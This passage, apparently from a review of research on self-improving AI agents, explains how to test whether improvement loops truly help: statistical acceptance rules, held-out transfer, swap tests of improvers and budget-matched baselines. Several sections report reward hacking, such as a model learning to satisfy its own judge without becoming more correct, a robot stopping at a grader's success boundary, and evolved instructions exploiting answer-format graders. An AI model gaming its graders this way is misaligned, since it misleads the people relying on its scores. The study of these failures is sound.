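5. The improver learns only which candidate REUSE accepted, if any. It sees no scores or logs from the evaluation tasks.

Because the improver sees only these decisions, there is a limited number of ways in which the evaluation tasks can influence it. If the loop has accepted p changes before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE divides the permitted error α among all of them, which gives each comparison

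δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

Here δ is an error probability, unlike the δ in Cai and colleagues' rule. The test uses part of it, and a lower bound on the size of the improvement uses the rest.

This guarantee is very demanding when there are few tasks. Suppose there are 100 evaluation tasks, the improver proposes one candidate per round, and the two versions being compared get different results on 30 tasks. An ordinary 5% test requires the candidate to win at least 20 of those 30. With α = 5% and half of δ going to the test, REUSE requires at least 23 wins in the first round. In round 20, after three accepted changes, it requires the candidate to win all 30.

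The smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect with n tasks is about √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the versions get different results. In the same example, with d = 0.3, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,200 tasks in the first round and 4,700 in round 20.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with 2,000 and 10,000 evaluation examples, far more than most agent benchmarks have. A small language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that predicts types of forest cover from tabular data. The researchers ran each rule 30 times and used another 50,000 examples to estimate which accepted changes were true improvements. These are the results with 2,000 examples:

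| Promotion rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate if it gains at all | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Choose parents as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 points |
| Apply a 5% test to each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
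| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE had no false acceptances, but the rule without any test produced an equally good final program. That rule's false acceptances evidently did little lasting harm, and the score on the 2,000 examples overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE is mainly useful to researchers who need to know which changes helped. A separate 5% test for each candidate removed most of the false acceptances but gave no guarantee for the whole run.

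The rule that divides the 5% equally requires a p-value below 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. With eight candidates per round, REUSE requires an even smaller p-value after its first accepted change, so its lead over that rule is surprising and may come partly from which candidates reached the test. Sun and colleagues also let the loop use development data to pick one candidate before the test, which makes the threshold less strict.

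### How much of the gain appears on held-out tasks

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to judge a large development gain. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by letting the improver compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, as well as read a single failed attempt. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 evaluations and 24 proposed changes. The researchers then froze the upgraded harnesses and tested them on two other benchmarks.

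| Tasks solved | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, development tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, held-out | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

If the loop scored 24 useless versions on all 60 development tasks, chance would produce a false gain of up to about 13 points. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the 42.4-point gain on Polyglot.

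Some real improvements may help only on Polyglot, because it consists of short programming exercises, while SWE-bench tasks require changes to large repositories. The much smaller gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other benchmarks therefore don't mean that the rest of the Polyglot gain was false. New tasks from the same benchmark are a better test for selection effects. The paper also reports 93.3% on Polyglot, apparently for the full set of 225 tasks. If so, the upgraded agent did about as well on tasks outside the development set as on those inside it.

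The held-out gains are also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark, which would mean the upgraded agent solved six more tasks on SWE-bench Pro and eight more on SWE-bench Multilingual. If the scores are independent, each gain is less than two standard errors, and the combined gain is about two standard errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repeats of the loop. They also didn't compare the upgraded agent with a starting agent that makes repeated attempts.

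RRSI shows the opposite pattern on legal tasks. Its harness gained 1.1 points on the development tasks, 2.3 on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, and 3.5 to 4.7 on three other benchmarks of professional work, though the abstract gives 4.3 as the largest gain outside the development benchmarks. Selection effects would normally make the development gain the largest, so these results show little sign of them. Chen and colleagues report that, without RRSI's restrictions, the loop reached the highest development score of any arm, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on other benchmarks, within a point of the starting harness.

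*ModularRSI* (2026) measured transfer in both directions between two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a harness developed on tasks related to SWE-bench gained 3.0 points, and one developed on tasks related to Terminal-Bench gained 2.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness developed on Terminal-Bench-related tasks gained 4.9 points, and the other gained 1.9. Transfer can therefore be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested methods at five levels of distance from the training conditions and also found that gains were inconsistent across levels.

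In 24 of the 114 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, development gains carried over only partly or not at all in at least one experiment, so such failures are common enough to expect. In six of the 24, the problem affected only a baseline, a reduced version or a rejected candidate. These counts don't give a failure rate, because most studies don't report the scores needed to check whether gains carried over.

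### When the final grader has the same bias

Held-out tasks don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the loop. If a model judge overrates long answers, for example, the loop may make the agent's answers longer, and the judge will overrate them on new tasks too.

Let b be the number of points by which the development grader overrates a version, and let λ be the share of this bias that the final grader repeats. If the final grader's other errors average zero, Chen and colleagues show that, on average,

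reported gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final version − b of the starting version).

A constant bias cancels out of the gain, but one that grows during the loop inflates it. If b rises from 4 to 16 points and λ is 0.5, the held-out gain is 6 points too high.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how large the error can become. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made it more likely to produce answers the judge accepted. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of exactly correct answers stayed at about 0.20. A final test with the same judge would have shown a gain of 22 points. When Zhou rewarded exactly correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overrating barely changed.

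Zhou also gave the answers from one training run to other judges. Each judge's acceptance rates give an estimate of the gain it would have reported and of its λ, assuming that accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%.

| Final judge | Reported gain | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model | 20 points | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 points | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 points | 0.3 |
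| Panel of three model families, all must accept | 7 points | 0.4 |

A larger model or one from another company can therefore still repeat much of the bias. Requiring several judges to agree doesn't remove it either, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers.

These conditions were unusually favourable to the bias, because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy left room for a large one. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points.

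Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's answer reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, while the model it judged was held to about 20%. The method should help less when the same tasks are difficult for both. Like voting, it is also harder to use for code patches.

An agent's sampling settings can also distort the comparison. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training a model against one judge raised that judge's acceptance of held-out answers from 57% to 91%, with no detectable rise in the accuracy of the model's greedy answers, produced by always choosing the most likely next word. Accuracy with random sampling rose by 13 and 23 points in two settings, because the model's samples became more like its greedy answers. The starting model could have got most of that gain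 without training by using greedy answers, so a static agent should be allowed to choose its sampling settings on the development tasks.

Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the final grader's bias against tests that run the result, experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Even a programmed check can be wrong. They describe a robotics loop whose accepted changes passed trials on new scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The grader counted a reach as successful at the edge of a sphere around the target, and the agent had learned to stop at that edge.

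## Testing whether the improver itself got better

Beating all four baselines at equal budgets shows that a loop is useful, but even a loop whose improver never changes could do that.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, AIDE². One research agent rewrites the code of another, which then attempts tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. The loop keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent beats the best score so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the final agent matched or beat a human-engineered agent on four held-out benchmarks. But that same human-engineered agent had proposed all 99 rewrites, and its own code stayed the same throughout, so the gains are good evidence that the rewritten agent improved but no evidence that the improver did.

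### Fixed-improver runs and swap tests

Two further comparisons test whether the improver got better. In one, researchers rerun the whole loop from the same starting agent with the same search budget, but don't let it change the improver. They then compare the final agent from this fixed-improver run with the final agent from the normal loop.

A swap test compares two improvers directly:

1. Save the improver from an early round and from a later one.
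2. Make two identical copies of one starting agent.
3. Let each improver work on its own copy, with the same search budget, development tasks and grader.
4. Score the two resulting agents on held-out tasks at the same deployment budget.
5. Repeat the test several times, because either improver can get lucky.

The result can depend on the starting agent, so researchers should state which one they used, or average over several that they chose in advance.

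The two copies have to be identical, and the later improver must not bring finished upgrades with it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the agent also acts as the improver. A swap test could have version 20 rewrite the code of version 0, but version 20 might copy its own editing tool across, and the test would then measure upgrades that the loop had already found. Chen and colleagues declined to count a comparison in a system called SwarmRSI as a swap test because the research notes it passed on contained parts of solutions.

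### Why a single run can't settle it

In an ordinary run, the agent and the improver change together, so each version of the improver works only on the agent from the same stage. If the gains grow, the improver may have become better, or the agent may have become easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. A run that starts at A and later reaches B shows only two of these four results:

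| Average gain | From agent A | From agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

The later improver looks 0.7 better, although the two are equally good on either agent. The same two observations would also occur if the earlier improver raised both agents' scores by 0.1 and the later one raised both by 0.8. Comparing only agents with equal scores doesn't help, since A and B have the same score. A's code could be hard to change, while B could have one bug that blocks every task.

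Rerunning the loop doesn't help either if each agent always comes with the same improver. Chen and colleagues prove that no number of such runs can separate the two explanations. Separating them requires other results, and the simplest way to get those is to run an improver on an agent it wasn't originally paired with.

Gains can also understate the improver's progress, because they shrink as an agent approaches the highest score its model can reach.

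### The swap test in MetaRSI

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test in which this happened. Their system can change a model's training data, harness and weights. A scheduler chooses which kind of change to make next and can also rewrite the instructions for proposing each kind. After each complete run of the loop, which the paper calls a term, another agent reads the record of the run and revises the scheduler. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the model being improved and also fills all of these roles, so no stronger model supplies ideas.

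The original improver worked on the starting system for one term. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system and ran a second term on each, one with the original improver and one with the updated improver. Both runs had the same budget and held-out tests. The table gives the average gain in percentage points across four benchmarks: two for coding agents, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics.

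| Improver | Gain from the starting system | Gain from the system after one term |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Updated | – | 7.2 |

The updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, and the swap test shows that the original improver would have gained only 4.9 from the same system. The updated improver is therefore 2.3 points better at this starting point. The run with updates alone could suggest that the improver had become worse, because its gains fell from 10.9 to 7.2.

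The lead is small but positive on all four benchmarks, from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.3 on the mathematics problems. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The mathematics set has 60 problems, so 3.3 points is two problems. The figures are averages over five runs. If each run scored every problem once and all outcomes were independent, the standard error of the 2.3-point lead would be about 1.3 points. Using the same problems for both improvers reduces the error, but differences between runs of the loop increase it.

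It is also unclear how general the advantage is. The updated improver comes from a revision based on the record of the first term, which shows which changes had worked on this system. Its lead may therefore consist of knowledge about one system and four benchmarks. Two more arms would help to find out:

- The original improver could read the same record as plain notes. If it then gained 7.2 points too, a memory would explain the lead.
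- Both improvers could work on a system that neither had seen, with different benchmarks. A lead there would be better evidence of a general skill.

The budgets are equal within the second term, but Tan and colleagues count the compute used to revise the improver separately. That is the right way to test which improver is better. A test of whether the revision was a good use of compute should give the original improver the same amount of extra compute to spend on more proposals.

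### The "ignition test" in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues asked whether an agent produced by their loop could replace the human-engineered agent as the improver. They call this the ignition test, since self-improvement could speed up only if the agents it produces are better improvers. Both arms started from AIDE₄₇, the best agent after the first 50 steps of the main run. The improver was AIDE₄₇ in one arm and the human-engineered agent in the other.

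Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score after roughly 20 steps, compared with roughly 40 for the human-engineered agent, which could mean it finds good changes sooner. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

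The final scores may not be the best way to compare the two improvers. The main run had also ended at 0.778, so 0.78 could be close to the highest score this kind of loop can reach on these tasks. If so, two improvers of different quality would end with similar scores, and speed would be the more useful measure. The final scores are also development scores, because Srikanth and colleagues considered it too expensive to test the final agents on the four held-out benchmarks.

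The human-engineered agent is also a strong baseline. It took two years to develop and scored 0.749 on the development tasks, compared with 0.703 for AIDE₀, the agent the loop started from. AIDE₄₇ could be a much better improver than AIDE₀ and still only match the human-engineered agent. Testing whether the loop made its own agent a better improver would require an arm in which AIDE₀ proposes the rewrites.

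Three runs per arm is few for any swap test. If repeated runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of s and the true difference between the improvers is d, then an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary 5% test takes about

16 × (s/d)²

runs per arm. With s and d both 2 points, that is 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for 100 steps, so 32 runs of 50 steps would take about four months one after another.

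### An early swap test

The idea of testing improvers in this way is older than today's agents. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the improver is a program that takes a solution, a way of scoring it and a language model, and returns a better solution. To improve itself, the program takes its own code as the solution. Its score is then the amount by which it improves solutions to other tasks. If L is the language model and û is this score, each round produces

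I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The improver is a separate program here, so it is easy to swap the original for the rewritten version and compare them. Both received the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. Chen and colleagues report that the rewritten improver did better than the original when GPT-4 was the language model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

All three models are now far out of date, so these failures are poor evidence about current models. But they show that an improver can be better with one model but not with another, so a team that moves its loop to a new model would have to repeat the swap test.

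A swap test also needs a grader that doesn't share the loop's mistakes, because an improver can become better at producing changes that judges like. In Chen and colleagues' MASS system, one model carries out the tasks, evaluates the results and improves the workflow. The swap test favoured the later model as the improver. But while MASS's scores from model judges rose, its results stayed flat on two benchmarks that run tests. One of the judges had also written the practice tasks.

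### Fixed-improver runs in two coding loops

Zhang and colleagues ran a fixed-improver baseline in which the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent made every modification. Upgraded versions solved tasks but never edited code for the next version. The full loop, which raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%, did better than this baseline.

If that lead holds up over many reruns, letting the improver change helped at some point. When all improvers are equally good, as in the example with A and B, runs with a fixed improver and runs with a changing one should end at the same score on average.

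However, the lead doesn't show that the final improver is better than the first. Suppose an agent gains a test runner in round 3 that makes it much easier to improve, then gets a cluttered prompt in round 10 that makes it worse at editing code. The loop could still finish ahead because of the test runner. By then the two runs are working on different agents, so their later gains can't be compared directly. A swap test between the starting agent and the version from round 20 would detect the decline.

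The result also depends on which part of the improver could change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that reads the logs and decides what to build next, and the loop can't edit it. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether better coding agents carry out changes better, and doesn't test whether they get better at choosing them.

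HyperAgents removes this restriction. It puts the agent that does the tasks and the improver, called the "meta agent", in one program that the meta agent can rewrite. The main experiments keep the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed. When the meta agent was also fixed, the loop made little or no progress.

That baseline may be easy to beat. The starting meta agent is deliberately simple. It receives the locations of the code and earlier results and the number of rounds left, and it is allowed to change anything. The paper also reports that earlier self-improving methods perform poorly outside coding unless someone customizes them, which suggests that a fixed improver can do much better if people adapt it to the task. A stronger baseline would be a fixed improver that people had tuned with as much compute as the loop spends changing its own improver.

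HyperAgents has a more informative experiment, which moved the improver to a new task. It ran the loop on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then applied the resulting programs to grading solutions to olympiad-level math problems, where they were still good at producing better agents. Chen and colleagues didn't count this as a swap test, because the task agent had moved together with the meta agent and could have caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues have since separated the two in an ablation, and they attribute nearly all of the benefit to the meta agent.

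This is stronger evidence than the fixed-improver run that the improver itself got better. The change of task also makes it less likely that the meta agent was reusing finished solutions. The features it had acquired included a persistent memory and a way to track performance, both of which could help with many kinds of task.

### What compounding would require

To show compounding, where the gains in the improver themselves grow, researchers need a series of swap tests, all with the same budget and the same starting agent or agents. In this invented example, improvers from four rounds of two different loops each work on the same starting agent:

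| Improver from | Loop 1: gain | Lead over previous improver | Loop 2: gain | Lead over previous improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 4 points | – | 4 points | – |
| Round 10 | 6 points | +2 | 5 points | +1 |
| Round 20 | 7 points | +1 | 7 points | +2 |
| Round 30 | 7.5 points | +0.5 | 11 points | +4 |

Later improvers are better in both loops, but the improvement compounds only in loop 2. A single swap test between rounds 0 and 10 would have favoured loop 1.

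Researchers have to specify in advance which quantity should grow, because different measures can disagree. Tan and colleagues continued both branches of their experiment to a fifth term and describe the result as compounding.

| Gain in points | Term 2 | Term 5 | Total after five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Improver updated after each term | 7.2 | 1.4 | 26.2 |
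| Lead of the updated improver | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.5 |

The updated improver's lead in total gain grew from 2.3 to 5.5 points, but that lead would grow as long as it gained more than the original improver in each term. Its lead within a single term shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, although the ratio of its gain to the original improver's rose from about 1.5 to 2.

These figures are inconclusive because only term 2 is a swap test. By the start of term 5, the branch with updates had gained 24.8 points and the branch without them 20.0, so the updated improver had less room for further gains. Its true advantage may have been larger than 0.7 points. To find out, Tan and colleagues would have to give both improvers the same system at the start of every term.

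Limited room for improvement can also distort a properly run series of swap tests. If the model can solve at most 70 of 100 tasks, no improver can raise the score of an agent that solves 50 by more than 20 points, so successively better improvers would seem to level off. Using several starting agents and some harder tasks reduces this problem.

The comparison should also count the compute used to produce each improver. In loop 2, the improver from round 30 gains 11 points and the one from round 20 gains 7. If the last ten rounds used five times as much compute as the ten before them, the lead doubled in points but fell per unit of compute. The original improver might also have gained 11 points if it had been given all the compute used to upgrade it.

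*Hyperagents* says that its results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Among the studies that Chen and colleagues examined, RSIFlow came close to the necessary design. It applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same starting agent, and the evolved improvers did better, but the paper didn't state that the improvers had equal budgets.

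## A complete comparison worked out in numbers

One experiment can include all four baselines and a null control. In this invented example, a coding agent fixes problems in code repositories. Researchers have 300 development tasks and 300 held-out tasks from the same mix of repositories, and an attempt costs $0.50 on average. Six arms get $3,000 per run:

- repeated attempts by the static agent
- the static agent with a memory
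- the static agent with curated instructions
- a swarm of static agents
- the self-improvement loop
- the same loop with random acceptance of changes

As a reference, a static agent makes one attempt at each held-out task, which costs $150 per run. The researchers run every arm five times from scratch, so each run of the loop produces its own upgrades and each run of the memory arm writes its own notes. The whole experiment costs 6 × 5 × $3,000 + 5 × $150 = $90,750.

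The $3,000 figure is arbitrary. Xie and colleagues instead ran their reference baseline to completion five times and used the median cost as the common budget, which makes sense when nobody knows in advance what a full run will cost.

### How each arm spends its $3,000

| Arm | Before the held-out test | Held-out test | Per held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | $0 | $3,000 | $10 (20 attempts) |
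| Swarm | $600 | $2,400 | $8 (shared by the team) |
| Memory | $2,850 | $150 | $0.50 |
| Curation | $2,850 | $150 | $0.50 |
| Loop | $2,850 | $150 | $0.50 |
| Loop with random acceptance | $2,850 | $150 | $0.50 |
| Single attempt (reference) | $0 | $150 | $0.50 |

The loop's search budget of $2,850 pays for:

- $150 to score the starting agent on all 300 development tasks
- $300 for the improver to write 30 proposals
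- $900 to test each proposal on 60 development tasks
- $1,200 to test the ten most promising on the other 240
- $300 to score the two best versions again on all 300, so that one lucky score doesn't decide which version the loop returns

The loop with random acceptance runs the same scoring as the normal loop. It accepts as many changes as a completed run of the normal loop did, and chooses between the last two versions by coin toss. It still rejects versions that don't run, because one broken version could otherwise ruin this arm's results and make the normal loop look good by comparison.

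The memory arm first tries three memory designs, each in two task orders. For each combination, the agent collects notes on 200 development tasks and attempts the other 100. If writing notes adds $0.10 to an attempt, this costs $1,020. The agent then uses the best design to work through all 300 development tasks ten more times, which costs $1,800. The last $30 goes to searching the notes for leaked test material.

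The curation arm spends $300 on two passes over the development tasks to find where the starting agent fails, $120 on writing twelve guides, $1,800 on scoring them and $600 on rescoring the best four. The remaining $30 goes to a pilot run to catch formatting mistakes.

The swarm spends $600 testing three team designs on 25 development tasks each. Its agents share one budget, unlike the groups in some other comparisons. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) includes a baseline called CORAL-4, which runs four complete systems for the full time allowed and reports the best of their four scores. That baseline has four times the compute of one system at the top level and also benefits from selecting the best score. The paper explains this and adds a comparison with a single CORAL system.

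The same problem would arise here if the researchers reported the best of an arm's five runs. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the best of five is on average 3.5 points above the mean, so they should report the mean for every arm.

### What each arm may see

Each task has visible tests, which the agent can run any number of times, and hidden tests, which decide whether the task counts as solved. Agents in every arm may see the results of both on development tasks, but on held-out tasks they don't see the hidden results until they have submitted an answer.

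All arms use the same model, including for proposing changes and writing notes and guides. They get the same number of hours of human preparation, and nobody may help during a run except after an infrastructure failure. Before the experiment, a small pilot on the development tasks sets the length of an attempt and the sampling settings.

The agents have no general internet access, because they might find solutions there. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* enforced a similar rule by letting its agents connect only to the model provider and, where the loop installed software, a package index.

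The quality of the visible tests largely determines how much the 20 repeated attempts are worth. As in the earlier examples, the starting agent always solves 30% of the tasks and solves another 40% half the time. Suppose that the visible tests pass every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong answers to the 40%. The arm submits one of the answers that passed, chosen at random. On the 40%, that answer is correct with probability

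0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

Repeated attempts therefore solve 30 + 40 × 0.8 = 62% of all tasks. Perfect tests would raise this to 70%, and useless ones would lower it to 50%.

### Equal total and equal deployment budgets

The same runs give two comparisons, which the researchers should report separately. At an equal total budget, each of the six arms has spent $3,000. At an equal deployment budget, the loop, its random-acceptance version, memory, curation and the single-attempt reference each have $0.50 per held-out task. The second comparison excludes repeated attempts and the swarm, because $0.50 buys only one attempt.

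The upgraded agent may cost more or less than $0.50 per attempt. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) describes coding agents that optimize other agents. On one of its benchmarks, many of the optimized agents no longer used a model, and the cost of running them fell almost to zero. On three others, the optimized agents cost more than the original, even though the optimizer was told to keep any increase small. If the upgraded agent in the invented experiment cost $0.75 per attempt, $150 would cover only 200 of the 300 held-out tasks. The simplest solution is to have the loop reject versions that cost more than $0.50 per attempt on average.

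In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent and a three-agent team the same total number of model calls to search for better prompts. The team then solved 76.9% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.80). Calls in this final test were not matched, and the team made 32.2 per task compared with 18.0 for the single agent. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might make better use of the team's extra roles.

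### How precise the comparison is

If repeated runs of an arm have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two arms is 3 × √(2/5) = 1.9 points. The researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from ten runs, so the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96:

2.31 × 3 × √(2/5) = 4.4 points.

An observed lead of 5 points would therefore be distinguishable from zero, but a lead of 4 wouldn't. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 6 points.

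The 3-point assumption is realistic. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran seven methods for improving agents a total of 1,030 times on four benchmarks. When they ran a method once and tested the result once, the score had a typical standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. They divide the variance into two parts:

variance of a score = σ² + τ²,

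where σ is the variation between tests of the same agent and τ is the variation in true quality between agents from different runs. For the invented starting agent, σ is √(120 × 0.25)/300, or 1.8 points, because it solves 120 of the 300 tasks half the time. This is close to the 1.5 points that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives as the median for fixed agents on SWE-bench Verified. If σ is also 1.8 for the upgraded agent, a total of 3 points implies that τ is 2.4.

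Testing each final agent more often reduces only σ, but it costs less than adding complete runs. Testing four times instead of once would narrow the interval for the difference between two learning arms from ±4.4 to ±3.7 points. The extra tests would cost $450 per run, or $9,000 across the four arms whose test costs $150. Getting the same precision by adding complete runs would cost more than $18,000.

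The ±4.4-point interval applies only to these 300 tasks. Another sample of similar tasks might favour a different arm. If the difference between two arms' chances of solving a task has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, including that variation widens the interval to about ±5.6 points.

The researchers should use wider intervals to claim that the loop beats at least one of the four baselines, because any of the four comparisons could favor it by chance. Claiming that it beats all four is already a strict test, since all four intervals must exclude zero.

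### Reading the results

The five runs might produce these averages:

| Arm | Tasks solved | Loop's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (reference) | 50% | 11 points | 6.6 to 15.4 |
| Memory | 55% | 6 points | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Loop with random acceptance | 56% | 5 points | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| Curation | 57% | 4 points | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| Swarm | 59% | 2 points | −2.4 to 6.4 |
| Loop | 61% | – | – |
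| Repeated attempts | 62% | −1 point | −5.4 to 3.4 |

At the same deployment budget, the upgraded agent is clearly better than the starting agent. It also beats the memory arm, so stored experience doesn't explain the whole gain. Choosing changes by score probably helped. But for the same $3,000, repeated attempts solved about as many tasks, and the interval excludes a lead of more than 3.4 points for the loop.

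The comparisons with curation and the swarm are undecided, which is different from a tie. Before the experiment, the researchers should choose the smallest lead that would matter to them, say 5 points. They can then rule out an important lead for the loop over repeated attempts, but not over curation, where a lead of 8 points is still possible. Detecting a true 4-point lead would take about ten runs per arm. They should plan any extra runs in advance, since adding runs until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

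The loop's tie with repeated attempts also depends on there being only 300 tasks. If there were 10,000, spreading the search compute over them would give the static agent only 1.6 attempts per task. It would solve about 54% of them, 7 points less than the loop.

Other results would lead to other conclusions:

| Result | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Loop beats only the single-attempt reference | The final agent is better, but a simpler method would have done as well | Use the cheapest baseline that ties with it |
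| Loop beats memory but ties with repeated attempts | The upgrades add more than experience, but no more than retries do | Work out how many later tasks would justify the search |
| Loop beats repeated attempts but ties with memory | Experience from the development tasks explains most of the gain | Use the memory, which is simpler |
| Loop ties with curation | One round of careful selection was enough | Find out which instruction or data made the difference |
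| Loop beats repeated attempts but ties with the swarm | Division of labour or communication helps | Check whether the loop built a team |
| Loop ties with random acceptance | The proposals helped, but choosing them by score did not | Use more development tasks or test each proposal more often |
| Loop loses to the single-attempt reference | The upgrades suit only the development tasks | Look for fixes that name particular tasks |
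| Loop beats every arm | The upgrades contain a better design, or a mixture of the simpler methods | Add combined arms |

The tie with random acceptance is plausible. Zeng and colleagues used 11 Terminal-Bench tasks to test how well common selection rules pick the better of two written skills. Comparing the skills on one attempt per task identified the better one 49.7% of the time, and neither this nor using model judges beat a coin toss. Some skills were better than others, since generating 100 skills and keeping the best one for each task scored 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than would be expected if all the skills were equally good. A loop with 300 development tasks should choose better than one with 11, but small improvements would still be hard to identify.

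A tie with curation can reveal a problem with the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues picked the one-sentence rule in each set of evolved instructions that seemed most responsible for the gain, and gave the original agent only that rule. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Most of these rules exploited a weakness in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers fixed those evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The curation arm should therefore include a one-sentence guide as one of its twelve guides.

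A loop can also beat repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *EvoMAS* solved 42.7% of tasks with 29 million tokens, while using a model judge to pick the best of ten attempts solved 37.8% with 40 million. Better selection might close some of the gap. According to the table, the next step would be to test whether memory or curation accounts for the lead.

### When the simpler methods need combining

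A self-improving agent can beat both a memory agent and an agent that retries, yet still lose to one that combines memory with retries. This can happen when memory and retries help with different tasks. Retries help with tasks the agent sometimes solves, while memory can supply a fact the agent needs for a task it would otherwise never solve.

Suppose a tenth of all tasks are ones the agent never solves without memory but solves half the time with it. The table also includes two upgraded agents that both solve 61% of tasks in one attempt. Agent A solves familiar tasks more reliably, and agent B can solve new ones. The last column uses the same imperfect tests as before.

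| Agent | Always solves | Solves half the time | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 30% | 40% | 50% | 62% |
| Starting agent with memory | 30% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Upgraded agent A | 52% | 18% | 61% | 66% |
| Upgraded agent B | 30% | 62% | 61% | 80% |

Memory alone adds 5 points and retries alone add 12, but together they add 20. A combined arm could spend $1,500 building the memory and $1,500 on ten attempts at each held-out task. If half the money is enough to build an equally good memory, this arm solves 70% of the tasks, more than either upgraded agent solves with one attempt per task.

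The loop should then also be allowed to spend half its budget on retries. Agent A would still lose to the memory agent, with 66% against 70%, while agent B would win easily.

The researchers can decide whether they need a combined arm by comparing which tasks each method solves. If memory solves almost no tasks that retries miss, combining them would add little. If each solves many tasks that the other misses, the combination is probably the strongest baseline. Each combined arm adds $15,000, so testing two of them, memory with retries and the loop with retries, would raise the total to $120,750.

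Another option is to combine several shorter loops. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) compared ways to allocate 512 model calls when evolving a solution. On one task with a small Qwen3 model, dividing the calls among several lines of development and favouring the promising ones scored 0.87, while greedy refinement scored 0.68. If a single loop does badly in the main experiment, an early bad choice might be the reason, and running several shorter loops would test that.

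### What to do with less money

Few research groups can spend $90,750 on one comparison, and even that total may be too low. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents write and update software tests, normally allows $3 per task. When it counted every task that cost more than $1 as a failure, Claude Code's success rate on writing tests fell from 70.6% to 44.2%. Many attempts by current agents therefore cost more than the $0.50 assumed here. At $1.50 per attempt, with all other costs scaled up to match, the experiment would cost $272,250.

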